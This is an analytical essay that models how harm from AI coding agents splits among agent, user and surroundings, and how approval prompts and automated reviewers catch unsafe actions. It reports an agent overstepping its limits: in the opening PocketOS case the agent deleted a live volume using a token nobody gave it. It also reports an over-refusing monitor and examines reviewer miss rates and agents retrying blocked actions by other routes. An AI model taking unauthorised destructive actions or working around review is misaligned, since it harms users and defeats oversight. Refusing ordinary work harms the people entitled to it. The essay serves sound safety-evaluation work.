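PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing changes) when it hit a credentials problem. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the delete command to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live data, and deleting it also erased the backups.

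By Crane's account, the user had asked for routine work in staging that did not require deleting a volume. The risk therefore came from the agent, which guessed at a fix and used a credential nobody had given it for the job, and from the systems around it. Crane says the token was created to manage web domains but also allowed deletions, and Railway's interface carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

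Nobody requested or knowingly approved the deletion. Either the user had switched approval off by letting Cursor run commands automatically, or prompts were on but this command didn't trigger one, so the user was never asked. An investigator would need the settings file and the session log to tell which. Crane, Cursor and Railway all have an obvious interest in how people divide the blame.

An approval prompt might not have saved the data. The command would have shown a volume's identifier, and a reviewer who believed the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it.

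### Three ways to divide responsibility

The PocketOS incident had several causes, and an analyst can handle such cases in three ways. The first is to assign each mishap to one cause, which keeps the totals simple. Wang and colleagues do this in their catalogue, where deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the task was unclear. The second is to count every contributing cause, as the file-damage collection does. This preserves more information, but the percentages add up to more than 100%. The third is to look for what would have prevented the harm, by changing one thing and seeing whether the harm still happens.

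Applying the third way to a real accident usually means guessing, but Wang and colleagues tested it by rebuilding reported incidents offline, with a control version that lacked only the suspected hazard. In their version of the Replit case, running the project's tests wipes the live database, while in the control the tests use a temporary one. Current models destroyed the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across all their replications, five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it.

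The researchers then took 208 sessions that had ended in harm, stopped each one just before the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again with one thing changed. Removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure in the task, at least halved the harm in 63 sessions (30%). Warning the model about the hazard, early or late, did so in 53. Seven kinds of change worked 207 times across 118 sessions, 62 of which had more than one change that worked. In 42 sessions, the model kept taking the harmful step and no change halved the harm, not even a warning immediately before the step.

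The 30% figure is the best available evidence on how much the user's wording contributes. But it applies to replications built around known hazards and combines requests with pressure such as urgency, so it isn't the share of real-world harm that users ask for.

Ten invented cases show how much the choice of method matters. "Every contributor" means everyone who made a mistake or let one through, even if the prompt was unclear. "Could have prevented it" means everyone who could have stopped the harm by acting differently, whether or not they made a mistake. A stands for the agent, U for the user and S for the surroundings.

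| Case | One cause | Every contributor | Could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent proposes deleting the only copy of a folder; user skims the prompt and approves | A | A, U | A, U |
| 2. Same deletion with prompts off; this user approves everything anyway | A | A, U | A |
| 3. User orders a deletion, wrongly sure of a backup on a drive the agent can't see | U | U | U |
| 4. Dismissed employee orders a wipe that they could easily do by hand | U | U, A | U |
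| 5. User asks for a test run; the tests erase live data, as the project's notes warn | S | S, A | S, A |
| 6. Hidden text on a web page makes the agent send a private file; the prompt doesn't name the file | S | S, A, U | S, A |
| 7. User gives no budget; agent rents an oversized server without checking prices | A | A, U | A, U |
| 8. Agent edits a file that the user had told it not to touch | A | A | A |
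| 9. User hands over an administrator password for a small job; agent deletes the wrong account | A | A, U | A, U |
| 10. Backup software wrongly reports success; user orders the originals deleted, and nobody opens the copies | S | S | S, A, U |

The agent's share comes out differently each time:

| Measure | One cause | Every contributor | Could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that involve the agent | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
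| Agent's share if each case is split equally | 50% | 43% | 48% |
| Cases that involve only the agent | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

A vendor could truthfully say that its agent was solely responsible for one mishap in ten, and a critic could truthfully say it was involved in eight. Two ways of counting give eight, but they cover different cases. Counting the mishaps the agent contributed to includes the dismissed employee's case, where the agent should have refused even though refusing would have changed nothing. Counting the mishaps it could have prevented leaves out that case and includes the faulty backup, where the agent did nothing wrong but could have opened a file and found it empty.

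Case 2 shows a difficulty with the prevention method. Switching prompts back on would have saved the folder only if the user had refused the deletion. If the user resembled the paid testers, who refused 13.6% of planted commands, prompts would prevent about one such deletion in seven. The user's responsibility under this method then depends on a miss rate that may be poorly known.

Prevention is the most useful method for deciding what to fix, because it shows which changes would work. Counting every contributor suits a public collection of reports, where nobody can rerun the accident. The single-cause method is convenient for comparing agents, but only if the rule for choosing the cause is fixed in advance and the people applying it don't know which agent was involved.

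### Whether requested harm belongs in the agent's score

One argument for excluding harm that the user requested is that people are entitled to delete their own files, and an agent that does so on request has done its job. Counting these cases also makes scores hard to compare, since the same agent would look worse with careless users than with careful ones, and it rewards refusal. MirrorGuard, a monitoring system that Ding and colleagues tested, brought one agent's harm rate on OS-Blind down to 16.0% but refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks.

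The argument for counting harm from actions the user requested is that the loss is the same whoever asked, and the agent is often better able to foresee it. Wang and colleagues had a model examine 164 harmful sessions from two agents. The agent had already read something that revealed the hazard in 64 of them, but it didn't name the hazard before acting in any of the 164. A user who asks for a test run may not know which database the tests use, while the agent can read the configuration file. The harm may also fall on other people, such as customers whose records are lost, and the user's consent doesn't cover them.

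Excluding actions the user explicitly requested is also open to abuse, because someone has to decide what counts as an explicit request. A vendor that reads "clean up the server" as permission to delete anything on it can classify most of its agent's overreach as requested by the user, and so exclude it.

Each argument is right about a different quantity. An estimate of total harm has to include requested harm, since users lose their files whether or not they asked for the risky action. A comparison between agents should leave out informed requests that affect only the user's own property, but include careless and incomplete instructions wherever the agent could have discovered the danger. Malicious requests fit best in a separate refusal score, reported next to the share of ordinary requests that the agent wrongly refused.

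Anyone who excludes requested harm from the numerator must also remove from the denominator every task in which the user asked for harm. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. The user asks for harm in 20 of them, and the agent complies in 15. The agent also causes harm in eight of the other 80, where the user didn't ask for it. The total harm rate is 23%, and the rate of unrequested harm is 8 in 80, or 10%. Dropping the 15 from the numerator but still dividing by 100 gives 8%, which makes the agent look safer only because some users asked for harm.

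## Combining the agent's error rate with the reviewer's miss rate

After deciding which mishaps to count, an analyst can make a first estimate of harm using only the agent's unsafe-action rate, the coverage and the reviewer's miss rate. This estimate includes only harm from actions the agent proposes, so harm from actions users request needs a separate term.

### The basic formula

Let $q$ be the share of tasks in which the agent attempts an unsafe action, $c$ the coverage and $m$ the miss rate. An attempt can get through in two ways. Either it never reaches a reviewer, which has probability $1-c$, or it reaches one who lets it through, which has probability $c \cdot m$. The share of tasks that end in harm is therefore

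$$H = q\,[(1-c) + c\,m]$$

Suppose the agent attempts something unsafe in 2% of tasks:

| Reviewer | Coverage | Miss rate | Tasks that end in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Anthropic's paid testers | 100% | 86.4% | 1.73% |
| Like Anthropic's paid testers | 50% | 86.4% | 1.86% |
| Careful | 100% | 10% | 0.20% |
| Careful | 50% | 10% | 1.10% |

Losing half the coverage increases the harm by only about 8% when the reviewer misses most harmful actions, but makes it five and a half times as large when the reviewer is careful.

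The formula is easier to reason with if it uses the catch rate, $k = 1-m$:

$$H = q\,(1 - c\,k)$$

Review prevents a share $c \cdot k$ of the harm, so a product can ask for approval less often without allowing more harm if people then read the requests carefully enough to make up for it. A setting that kept Anthropic's testers at their early catch rate of 17% could leave about 70% of unsafe actions unreviewed and still stop as many as if they reviewed every action at their late catch rate of 5%.

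Coverage and $q$ are both easy to get wrong. Coverage can be far higher than the share of commands that trigger a prompt, because a user who sees prompts for a tenth of the agent's commands may still see nearly all of the dangerous ones. And $q$ has to include the risky actions that the agent asks about first, which some harnesses count as safe.

### Several attempts and a tiring reviewer

The formula assumes one unsafe attempt per affected task. If the agent makes $n$ attempts in a session and each gets through with probability $s = 1-ck$, the expected number of harmful actions is $ns$. If the reviewer's decisions are independent, the chance of at least one is

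$$1-(1-s)^n$$

If an agent attempts five harmful actions and the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each one, an average of 0.5 will get through, and there is a 41% chance that at least one will. The average is the better measure when each action does separate damage, such as deleting another folder. The chance of at least one is better when the first success does most of the damage, as with a leaked password.

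One person's decisions tend to be alike, so the chance that at least one harmful action gets through may be lower than if each decision were independent. If nine users in ten catch every harmful action and the tenth approves them all, that chance falls to 10%, while the average number that get through stays at 0.5.

To allow for fatigue, replace the single miss rate with an average:

$$\bar m = \sum_i w_i\,m_i$$

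Here $m_i$ is the miss rate at the $i$-th prompt, and $w_i$ is the share of reviewed unsafe actions that appear at that prompt. Anthropic published only the early and late catch rates, so the curve between them is a guess. Suppose that the catch rate falls in a straight line from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, then stays at 5%, and that unsafe actions are equally likely at every prompt. With full coverage, $H$ rises only slightly, from 1.71% for sessions of 20 prompts to 1.84% for sessions of 100.

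Fatigue would raise $H$ far more with a careful reviewer. If someone started out catching 90% of unsafe actions and declined by the same proportion, they would catch only about 42% in a 100-prompt session. $H$ would then be 1.15% instead of 0.20%.

### Radpour's case for judging the pair

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that safety belongs to the human and the AI jointly, so testing the AI alone misjudges it. Radpour's target is LabSafety Bench, in which Zhou and colleagues tested whether models could identify laboratory hazards. They concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy, partly because none got above 70% on that task. Radpour replies that a model with 70% accuracy can still be valuable as a second check, because a hazard goes unnoticed only if the researcher and the model both miss it:

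| Researcher | Hazards the researcher finds | Hazards the AI finds | Hazards both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, with a weak AI | 80% | 60% | 8% |
| Rested, with an average AI | 80% | 70% | 6% |
| Tired, on a night shift | 50% | 70% | 15% |

The general point is right, and it applies to agents too. An agent that attempts harm in 2% of tasks causes harm less often with a reviewer who catches 90% of attempts (0.20% of tasks) than an agent that attempts harm in 1% of tasks does with a reviewer like the testers (0.86%). But the AI in Radpour's examples only gives advice. Its closest equivalent here is an automated reviewer working alongside a person, since the agent is the source of the hazard rather than a second reviewer.

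Each figure in the last column is the product of two miss rates, such as 20% and 30%. Multiplying them is correct only if the errors are independent. Radpour recognises that errors become correlated when people defer to a wrong AI, but expects them to stay "largely uncorrelated" when the AI only advises or audits, because a model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision. This rules out some shared causes of error, but not the most obvious one, that some hazards are hard for both people and models to spot.

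Suppose half of all hazards are easy, and the person and the AI each miss 10% of them. The other half are hard, and each misses 50%. Each then misses 30% overall, and multiplying the two rates gives 9% as the share of hazards that both miss. The actual share is 13%, even though their errors are independent within each half.

Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is good evidence that a second check can help, but we can't use it to test whether the two sets of errors are independent without knowing the AI's own error rate.

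*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI was being deceptive and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three people was wrong on 37.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 34.7%. If these errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 13.0% of questions, but both were wrong on 22.0%. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that models find difficult, so the size of this gap may not carry over to permission prompts.

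People also made more of the same mistakes as the AI after seeing its suggestions. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, they were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when Sonnet showed them three possible answers, although their accuracy across all questions barely changed. The share of unsafe household robot plans that people judged correctly fell from 89.7% without help to between 81.2% and 84.9%, depending on the kind of help. The researchers can't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random, and only 11 people judged the robot plans unaided, so the size of these drops is uncertain.

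People may also ignore the AI when it is right. If Radpour's rested researcher acted on only half of the average AI's correct warnings, 13% of hazards would get through instead of 6%.

A person may still be a better second check than another model, because human and model errors overlap less. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, compared with 0.60 between two models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake images as legal evidence, found a wider gap. Across 999 images, the correlation between people's correctness and any one model's was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that a model reviewing code from a similar model is likely to share its blind spots. However, a person who hardly ever catches errors adds little protection, even if their errors are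 independent of the model's.

### Overlap in the planted-command experiment

In the planted-command experiment, people and the automated reviewer judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic published each side's total and the number that each caught alone, and subtraction gives the rest:

| | People refused | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated review blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
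| Automated review allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Both missed 110 commands, or 10.4%. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been

$$\frac{116}{1053} \times \frac{910}{1053} \approx 9.5\%$$

People refused 14.6% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. They were therefore less useful on the commands it allowed, where a second check was most needed. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.005, but it treats all 1,053 commands as independent, and Anthropic doesn't report how many were distinct.

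If either reviewer could stop a command, adding people to automated review would raise the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain is small mostly because people caught so little. Even if their errors had been independent of the automated reviewer's, the catch rate would have risen to only 90.5%.

The rule for combining the two decisions matters much more. Suppose the product instead asks the user about every command the automated reviewer would block, and treats the answer as final. If people answered as they did in the experiment, they would approve 800 of those 937 commands. Only 137 of the original 1,053 would be stopped (a catch rate of 13.0%). This figure is pessimistic, because a warning from the automated reviewer would presumably make people more careful. Still, a person can cancel nearly all the benefit of a good automated reviewer if their approval overrides its block.

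### Why an agent's own mistakes may be harder to see

Multiplying $q$ by $m$ is correct without assuming independence if $m$ is the miss rate on the agent's own unsafe actions. An analyst who takes $m$ from planted commands does assume independence, because they are assuming that people are as good at spotting the agent's real mistakes as they are at spotting planted commands.

That is doubtful, partly because planted commands can look out of place. The user may also share the false belief behind an agent's own mistake, because the mistake comes from the user's instruction and the files the agent is working with. If a folder called `old-backup` actually holds the live data, the agent may propose deleting it because of the name, and the user may approve for the same reason.

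Automated review shows a similar pattern. In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company. The 17% miss rate mentioned earlier comes from 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and the two sets contain different kinds of action. The 52 also include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so they leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

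In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, but they may not know what a command will destroy. This is an argument for asking people about their intentions and having software assess the technical danger, though nobody has measured how much it would help.

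### Bounds when the overlap is unknown

An analyst who knows both miss rates, $m_1$ and $m_2$, but not how far the misses overlap can still limit the answer:

$$\max(0,\; m_1+m_2-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both miss}) \;\le\; \min(m_1,\, m_2)$$

The upper limit applies when the better reviewer catches everything the weaker one catches, so the weaker reviewer adds nothing. Radpour's 6% could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. For the tired researcher, the range is 0% to 30%, so even in the worst case the pair misses less than the researcher alone, who misses half.

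If the errors are positively related, as they usually are when some cases are harder than others, the lower limit rises to the product of the two rates. For the planted commands, this leaves a range of 9.5% to 11.0%. The range is narrow because people missed so many of the commands that their review could lower the combined rate only slightly. When the overlap is unknown, the cautious choice is the upper limit, which assumes the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

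In real use, nobody knows how many dangerous actions both reviewers missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) shows how to calculate a minimum for that number, using an invented example of three AI reviewers selecting conference papers. Among the good papers that the third reviewer didn't pick, the first picked 30 that the second didn't, the second picked 30 that the first didn't, and both picked 6. If the first two reviewers' choices are positively related, all three missed at least $30 \times 30 / 6 = 150$ good papers.

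The planted commands can be used to check this method because the true number of joint misses is known. Someone who saw only the commands that at least one reviewer caught would calculate $800 \times 6 / 137 \approx 35$ joint misses. The real number was 110. The calculated figure is a valid minimum, but as an estimate it is too low by a factor of about three. A better estimate requires checking a random sample of the actions that both reviewers allowed, which is slow when dangerous actions are rare.

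### The common-cause model

Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because two safety devices may share a power supply or a badly written maintenance procedure. Their most common method is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, it splits a device's failures into independent ones and ones with a shared cause that disables every device at once. The beta factor, $\beta$, is the shared fraction. For two reviewers with the same miss rate $m$, a simple version is

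$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \beta m + [(1-\beta)\,m]^2$$

If two reviewers each miss 10% of the time and a fifth of those misses have a shared cause, both miss about 2.6% of the time, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Most of that 2.6% comes from the shared cause, so reducing each reviewer's other misses would achieve little.

People and automated reviewers have very different miss rates, which the original model doesn't allow for. Rausand and Lundteigen describe using the geometric mean of the two rates as a workaround, but warn that this can be unrealistic when the rates differ greatly. For the planted commands, the geometric mean of 11.0% and 86.4% is 31%, and a beta factor of 0.65 would then give a joint miss rate of 21%. The joint rate can't be that high, because the automated reviewer missed only 11.0% by itself.

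Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, avoid this by applying the shared fraction, which they call $\gamma$, to the stronger component's failure rate. With two reviewers, the chance of a shared failure is $g = \gamma \min(m_1, m_2)$, and

$$P(\text{both miss}) = g + \frac{(m_1-g)(m_2-g)}{1-g}$$

This equals the product of the two miss rates when $\gamma$ is 0 and the stronger reviewer's miss rate when $\gamma$ is 1, so it stays between the limits for positively related errors.

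Fitting this to the planted commands gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.65, as if nearly two-thirds of the automated reviewer's misses had a cause that also made people miss the command. The estimate depends heavily on the six commands that only people caught, and anything from about 0.2 to 0.9 is plausible. It is still far above the 1% to 10% that Rausand and Lundteigen report from a standard checklist for sensors. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of errors is a poor guide to their independence here. It is only 0.09, but with miss rates this far apart it could not have exceeded 0.14.

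The same idea can describe an agent and its user. Suppose a quarter of the agent's unsafe actions rest on a false belief that the user shares, and the user approves all of those. A reviewer who catches 90% of the rest has a real miss rate of

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.10 = 32.5\%$$

With $q$ at 2% and full coverage, $H$ is 0.65%, more than three times the 0.20% that the planted-command style of test would suggest.

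*Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), which models organisations of people and agents, also includes a separate chance that an AI reviewer copies an earlier decision. The same term can describe a person who sees a label showing that an automated check found no problem. If automated review misses 11% and a careful person independently misses 10%, both miss 1.1%. If the person copies the label's result half the time, both miss about 6%. Asking for the person's decision before showing the label should prevent this copying, though it wouldn't help with a misleading folder name.

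Tunctürk and colleagues also treat the rule for combining decisions as something that can fail. They had three models read hazard statements from chemical records and took a majority vote. In their calculations, the vote protected against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. A voting step that failed 5% of the time would largely have erased the vote's advantage over the middle model. They tested only nine substances, and no people took part, but their advice to compare a combined system with its best single member also applies to approvals. By that comparison, adding the testers to automated review gained 0.6 percentage points.

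### Where the filter model breaks

The formula assumes that review either stops an action or lets it through and has no other effect. But when an agent responds to its user, both approval and refusal can have other effects.

A refusal may send the agent to another route. Claude Code instructs a blocked agent not to work around the block, and Anthropic says that Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user, but gives no rate. Suppose that after each block there is a probability $r$ that the agent tries another unsafe action, and the reviewer is just as likely to miss that one. With full coverage, the chance that the original problem eventually leads to harm is

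$$s = \frac{m}{1-(1-m)\,r}$$

For a reviewer who misses 10% and an agent that tries again half the time, this chance is 18%, so $H$ rises from 0.20% to 0.36%. If the second route avoids review altogether, the chance is 55% and $H$ is 1.10%. This is a good reason to measure what agents do after a refusal and to record whether the harm happened later in the session. Claude Code's limit on repeated blocks reduces the risk from persistent attempts, but doesn't help when the classifier never checks the route.

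Approving an action can also make the agent's later mistakes more serious, if it gives the agent a password or a wider permission. It can weaken automated review too, since some of the classifier's misses happened because it treated approval of one action as consent to a similar one. In the experiment by Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, letting agents ask a simulated user for confirmation raised the rate of harmful behaviour.

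The formula can't produce an $H$ greater than $q$. If a trial with a user shows more harm than $q$, and the test that measured $q$ already counted the agent's requests, the user has changed the agent's behaviour. Adjusting the miss rate can't correct for this, so the analyst has to measure harm over whole sessions with the user present.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one thing at a time, starting from $q = 2\%$ and full coverage. Its last two columns give the share of tasks that end in harm.

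| Change | Reviewer like the testers (catches 13.6%) | Careful reviewer (catches 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73% | 0.20% |
| Agent attempts half as many unsafe actions | 0.86% | 0.10% |
| Agent attempts twice as many | 3.46% | 0.40% |
| Coverage falls to 90% | 1.76% | 0.38% |
| Coverage falls to 50% | 1.86% | 1.10% |
| Catch rate halves | 1.86% | 1.10% |
| User shares a quarter of the agent's false beliefs | 1.80% | 0.65% |
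| Agent tries another reviewed route after half of refusals | 1.85% | 0.36% |

With reviewers like the testers, the agent's error rate has by far the largest effect on harm. Halving it lowers the harm rate by 0.86 percentage points, while doubling the catch rate to 27.2% lowers it by only 0.27. Almost any failure in the review process would add little harm, because the process prevents so little.

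With a careful reviewer, coverage and the catch rate matter most. Letting one unsafe action in ten bypass review nearly doubles the harm, about as much as doubling the agent's error rate would. A team with careful reviewers should therefore look for allow-rules and unchecked routes before worrying about small differences between agents' test scores.

An input can also matter because its value is uncertain. When people were asked to approve every action, their miss rates ranged from about 40% in Yan's study to about 95% late in Anthropic's sessions. With $q$ at 2% and full coverage, $H$ then ranges from 0.81% to 1.90%, a factor of a little over two. Uncertainty about $q$ is probably larger. In the earlier example, the same agent scored from 2% to 10% depending on what the harness did in the user's place. Test tasks also contain far more dangerous choices than ordinary work, so a sandbox rate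 could easily be ten times too high for ordinary use. For a coding agent under manual review, counting how often dangerous choices come up in real sessions would therefore improve the estimate more than measuring the miss rate more precisely.

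## Weighting sandbox rates by the approval settings people use

Some users answer approval prompts themselves, some leave the decision to automated review, and some run the agent in bypass mode, so an estimate for one reviewer under one setting doesn't describe the whole product. To estimate harm across the product, an analyst can measure or model it under each setting, then average the results, weighting each by how much work people do under that setting. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification.

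### How post-stratification works

Suppose 70% of poll respondents are over 50, but only 40% of the country's adults are. If 60% of older people and 30% of younger people support a policy, the unweighted poll result is 51% support. Weighting each age group by its share of the population gives 42%. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for correcting biased samples, explains that the weights give each group the same share of the sample as it has of the population. The "post" in "post-stratification" means that the pollster sorts people into groups after collecting the sample.

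For approvals, the groups are the settings:

$$H = \sum_h P_h\,H_h$$

Here $P_h$ is the share of tasks that people run under setting $h$, and $H_h$ is the share of those tasks that end in harm.

An analyst can measure $H_h$ directly by running the same tasks under each setting. Ji and colleagues did this for two of Claude Code's settings, using 128 tasks. The agent completed 38 of them safely in bypass mode and 42 in auto mode. A direct test captures any change in the agent's behaviour between settings, but testing manual review this way requires people to answer the prompts. Modelling the harm as $H_h = q_h s_h$ is usually easier, where $q_h$ is the unsafe-action rate under that setting and $s_h$, the let-through share, is the share of unsafe attempts that go ahead. The let-through share includes coverage and the miss rate.

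The method's main assumption is that the people sampled from a group are like a random sample of that group, as *Prevalence and trend estimation from observational data with highly variable post-stratification weights* (2016) states for surveys. For approvals, the reviewers in an experiment would have to behave like the product's manual users, and the test tasks would have to resemble those users' work. Weighting corrects the proportions of the settings, but it doesn't correct a miss rate that is wrong because the reviewers faced no consequences for mistakes.

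Researchers already reweight other AI safety results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies benchmark failure rates by how common each kind of case is in real use, because a 1% failure rate matters far more for a common request than for a rare one. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) does something similar for security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions that users add to an agent. Skills with scripts made up 11.5% of the full collection, but the researchers made them 40% of the sample to have enough to study. Weighting for scripts and for the website each skill came from lowered the sample's vulnerability rate from 38.7% to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that automated detection gave for the whole collection.

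### A worked example

The mixes of approval settings in this example are hypothetical. In the example, the agent attempts something unsafe in 2% of tasks under every setting. The shares of unsafe attempts that manual and automated review let through come from Anthropic's planted-command experiment, and bypass mode lets everything through.

| Setting | Let-through share | Tasks that end in harm | Contribution in a 40/35/25 mix | Contribution in a 10/75/15 mix |
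|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review | 86.4% | 1.73% | 0.69 points | 0.17 points |
| Automated review | 11% | 0.22% | 0.08 points | 0.17 points |
| Bypass | 100% | 2.00% | 0.50 points | 0.30 points |
| Whole product | | | **1.27%** | **0.64%** |

The first total comes from

$$2\% \times (0.40 \times 0.864 + 0.35 \times 0.11 + 0.25 \times 1.00) \approx 1.27\%$$

Changing the mix of approval settings halves the harm rate, even though the agent, the people and the automated reviewer stay the same. Most of the difference comes from the share of tasks under automated review. Moving ten tasks in every hundred from manual to automated review lowers the total rate by about 0.15 percentage points, while moving them from manual review to bypass raises it by 0.03. With reviewers like these testers, an analyst needs a good estimate of the share of tasks under automated review, but can tolerate some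 error in the split between manual review and bypass.

With careful reviewers who catch 90% of unsafe actions, the 40/35/25 mix gives a rate of 0.66%, and bypass mode accounts for about three-quarters of that. In that case, the analyst should put more effort into measuring how much work people do in bypass mode.

Standing allow-rules have no separate row because people usually combine them with manual review, where they reduce coverage. If allow-rules approved 30% of the unsafe actions under manual review, the let-through share would rise from 86.4% to 90.5%, and the total for the 40/35/25 mix would rise from 1.27% to 1.30%.

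### Where the 11% comes from

The 11% comes from the planted commands alone, and tests with other actions have given very different results.

The widest departure comes from AmPermBench, which Ji and colleagues built to test auto mode independently. Its 128 requests cover routine system administration, such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting failed services. The user's aim is clear, but many requests are vague about the target or extent of the action. Things the user has authorised the agent to change sit next to similar things it must leave alone. Fixed rules determine which is which, so the labels don't depend on anyone's guess about what the user meant.

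The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of the unsafe actions (81.0%, 95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The classifier did not check 51 of the 142, so its coverage was 64%. It allowed 64 of the 91 it checked, a miss rate of 70.3%.

In AmPermBench, the classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it reviewed (31.9%). In Anthropic's sample of 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, it wrongly blocked only 0.4%. A stricter classifier would have blocked more safe actions but missed fewer unsafe ones. Both error rates were high in AmPermBench, which suggests that its safe and unsafe actions were harder to tell apart.

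That sample of 10,000 calls measures only false blocks, and Anthropic's 17% miss rate from March 2026 covers only overreach that people had noticed, so no published figure gives the miss rate on a random sample of real traffic. Ji and colleagues say their result isn't directly comparable with the 17% because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They also tested only one model, ran each request once, and describe the classifier as it was in April 2026.

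The table puts each result into the two mixes and keeps everything else the same.

| Test of automated review | Unsafe actions let through | Harm, 40/35/25 mix | Harm, 10/75/15 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | 1.23% | 0.56% |
| Anthropic with Apollo Research, synthetic attacks after strengthening | 7% | 1.24% | 0.58% |
| Anthropic, 1,053 planted commands | 11% | 1.27% | 0.64% |
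| Anthropic, 52 cases of real overreach | 17% | 1.31% | 0.73% |
| Ji and colleagues, 142 unsafe actions on ambiguous requests | 81% | 1.76% | 1.69% |

Anthropic's own figures make little difference to the total. With the AmPermBench figure, moving most of the work to automated review hardly reduces harm. But that row is biased against the automated reviewer, because it combines the reviewer's result on ambiguous requests with people's result on obviously dangerous commands. Nobody has measured how many of the AmPermBench actions people would approve. Where possible, an analyst should use the same set of actions to measure the share let through under every setting. The planted commands are the only large set that allows this for a coding agent.

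The rate also depends on what the product does when its reviewer flags an action. Claude Code's classifier blocks actions it considers dangerous, but the automated reviewer in Yan's study passed them to the user, and people approved 46.1% of the overreach. In such a product, the share let through under automated review is 46.1%, however good the reviewer is at spotting danger. With that figure and Yan's 40.3% for manual review, the 40/35/25 mix gives a rate of 1.15% and the 10/75/15 mix gives 1.07%, so moving people to automated review would barely lower the rate.

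### Users, sessions, hours or actions

The weights have to use the same unit as the sandbox rate, so if $q$ is a share of tasks, each weight should be too. Vendors rarely publish task shares, so analysts are likely to use whatever figures they can find instead. An invented example shows how much this can matter. At one company, 60 people use manual review, 25 use automated review and 15 use bypass mode. Each manual user runs five one-hour sessions a week, with 25 actions an hour because the agent often has to wait for an answer. Everyone else runs ten three-hour sessions a week, with 50 actions an hour.

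| Weighted by | Manual | Automated | Bypass | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 60% | 25% | 15% | 1.39% |
| Sessions | 43% | 36% | 21% | 1.25% |
| Hours | 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.06% |
| Actions | 11% | 56% | 33% | 0.98% |

The estimate falls as the unit gets smaller because people on automated review account for a far larger share of the work than of the users. If people who bypass approval were the busiest instead, the estimate could rise.

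Each row measures something different. Weighting by users gives the average person's risk per task, which would suit a survey of how well the product protects its customers. Weighting by actions suits an estimate of total damage if every action is equally likely to be unsafe. Session weights can reasonably replace task weights only if sessions contain about the same number of tasks under every setting. That seems unlikely, since Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to let the agent work longer without interruption.

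### Settings that change during a session

A session that starts in auto mode may not stay in it, because the user can switch modes at any time and Claude Code returns to manual prompts after repeated blocks. The actions that follow those blocks are probably riskier than usual, so an analyst who sorts whole sessions by starting mode would attribute harm from actions a person approved to automated review.

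Settings files can also misstate which approval mode a session uses. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a session set to auto mode starts in manual mode if auto mode isn't available to it. A session also starts in manual mode if the project's own settings file specifies bypass mode, because that file can't turn bypass mode on. Counting the files that contain each setting would therefore overstate the use of automated review and bypass. The most reliable record is the setting in force when the agent proposes each action.

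### Risky work concentrated in one setting

The worked example assumes that the agent meets the same risks under every setting. If tasks in bypass mode involve unsafe actions twice as often, the 40/35/25 mix gives

$$2\% \times (0.40 \times 0.864 + 0.35 \times 0.11) + 4\% \times 0.25 \approx 1.77\%$$

This calculation keeps the rate at 2% for the other settings, so the average across the product rises to 2.5%. If 2% is already the product-wide average, the rates would have to be 1.6% under manual and automated review and 3.2% in bypass mode, and the total would be 1.41%. An analyst should check whether the 2% is the rate for the other settings or the average for the whole product, because the original estimate rises by 0.50 percentage points in the first case and only 0.14 in the second.

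Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users follow this advice, the most dangerous work will be under manual review. Doubling the rate of unsafe actions under manual review, instead of in bypass mode, gives 1.96%.

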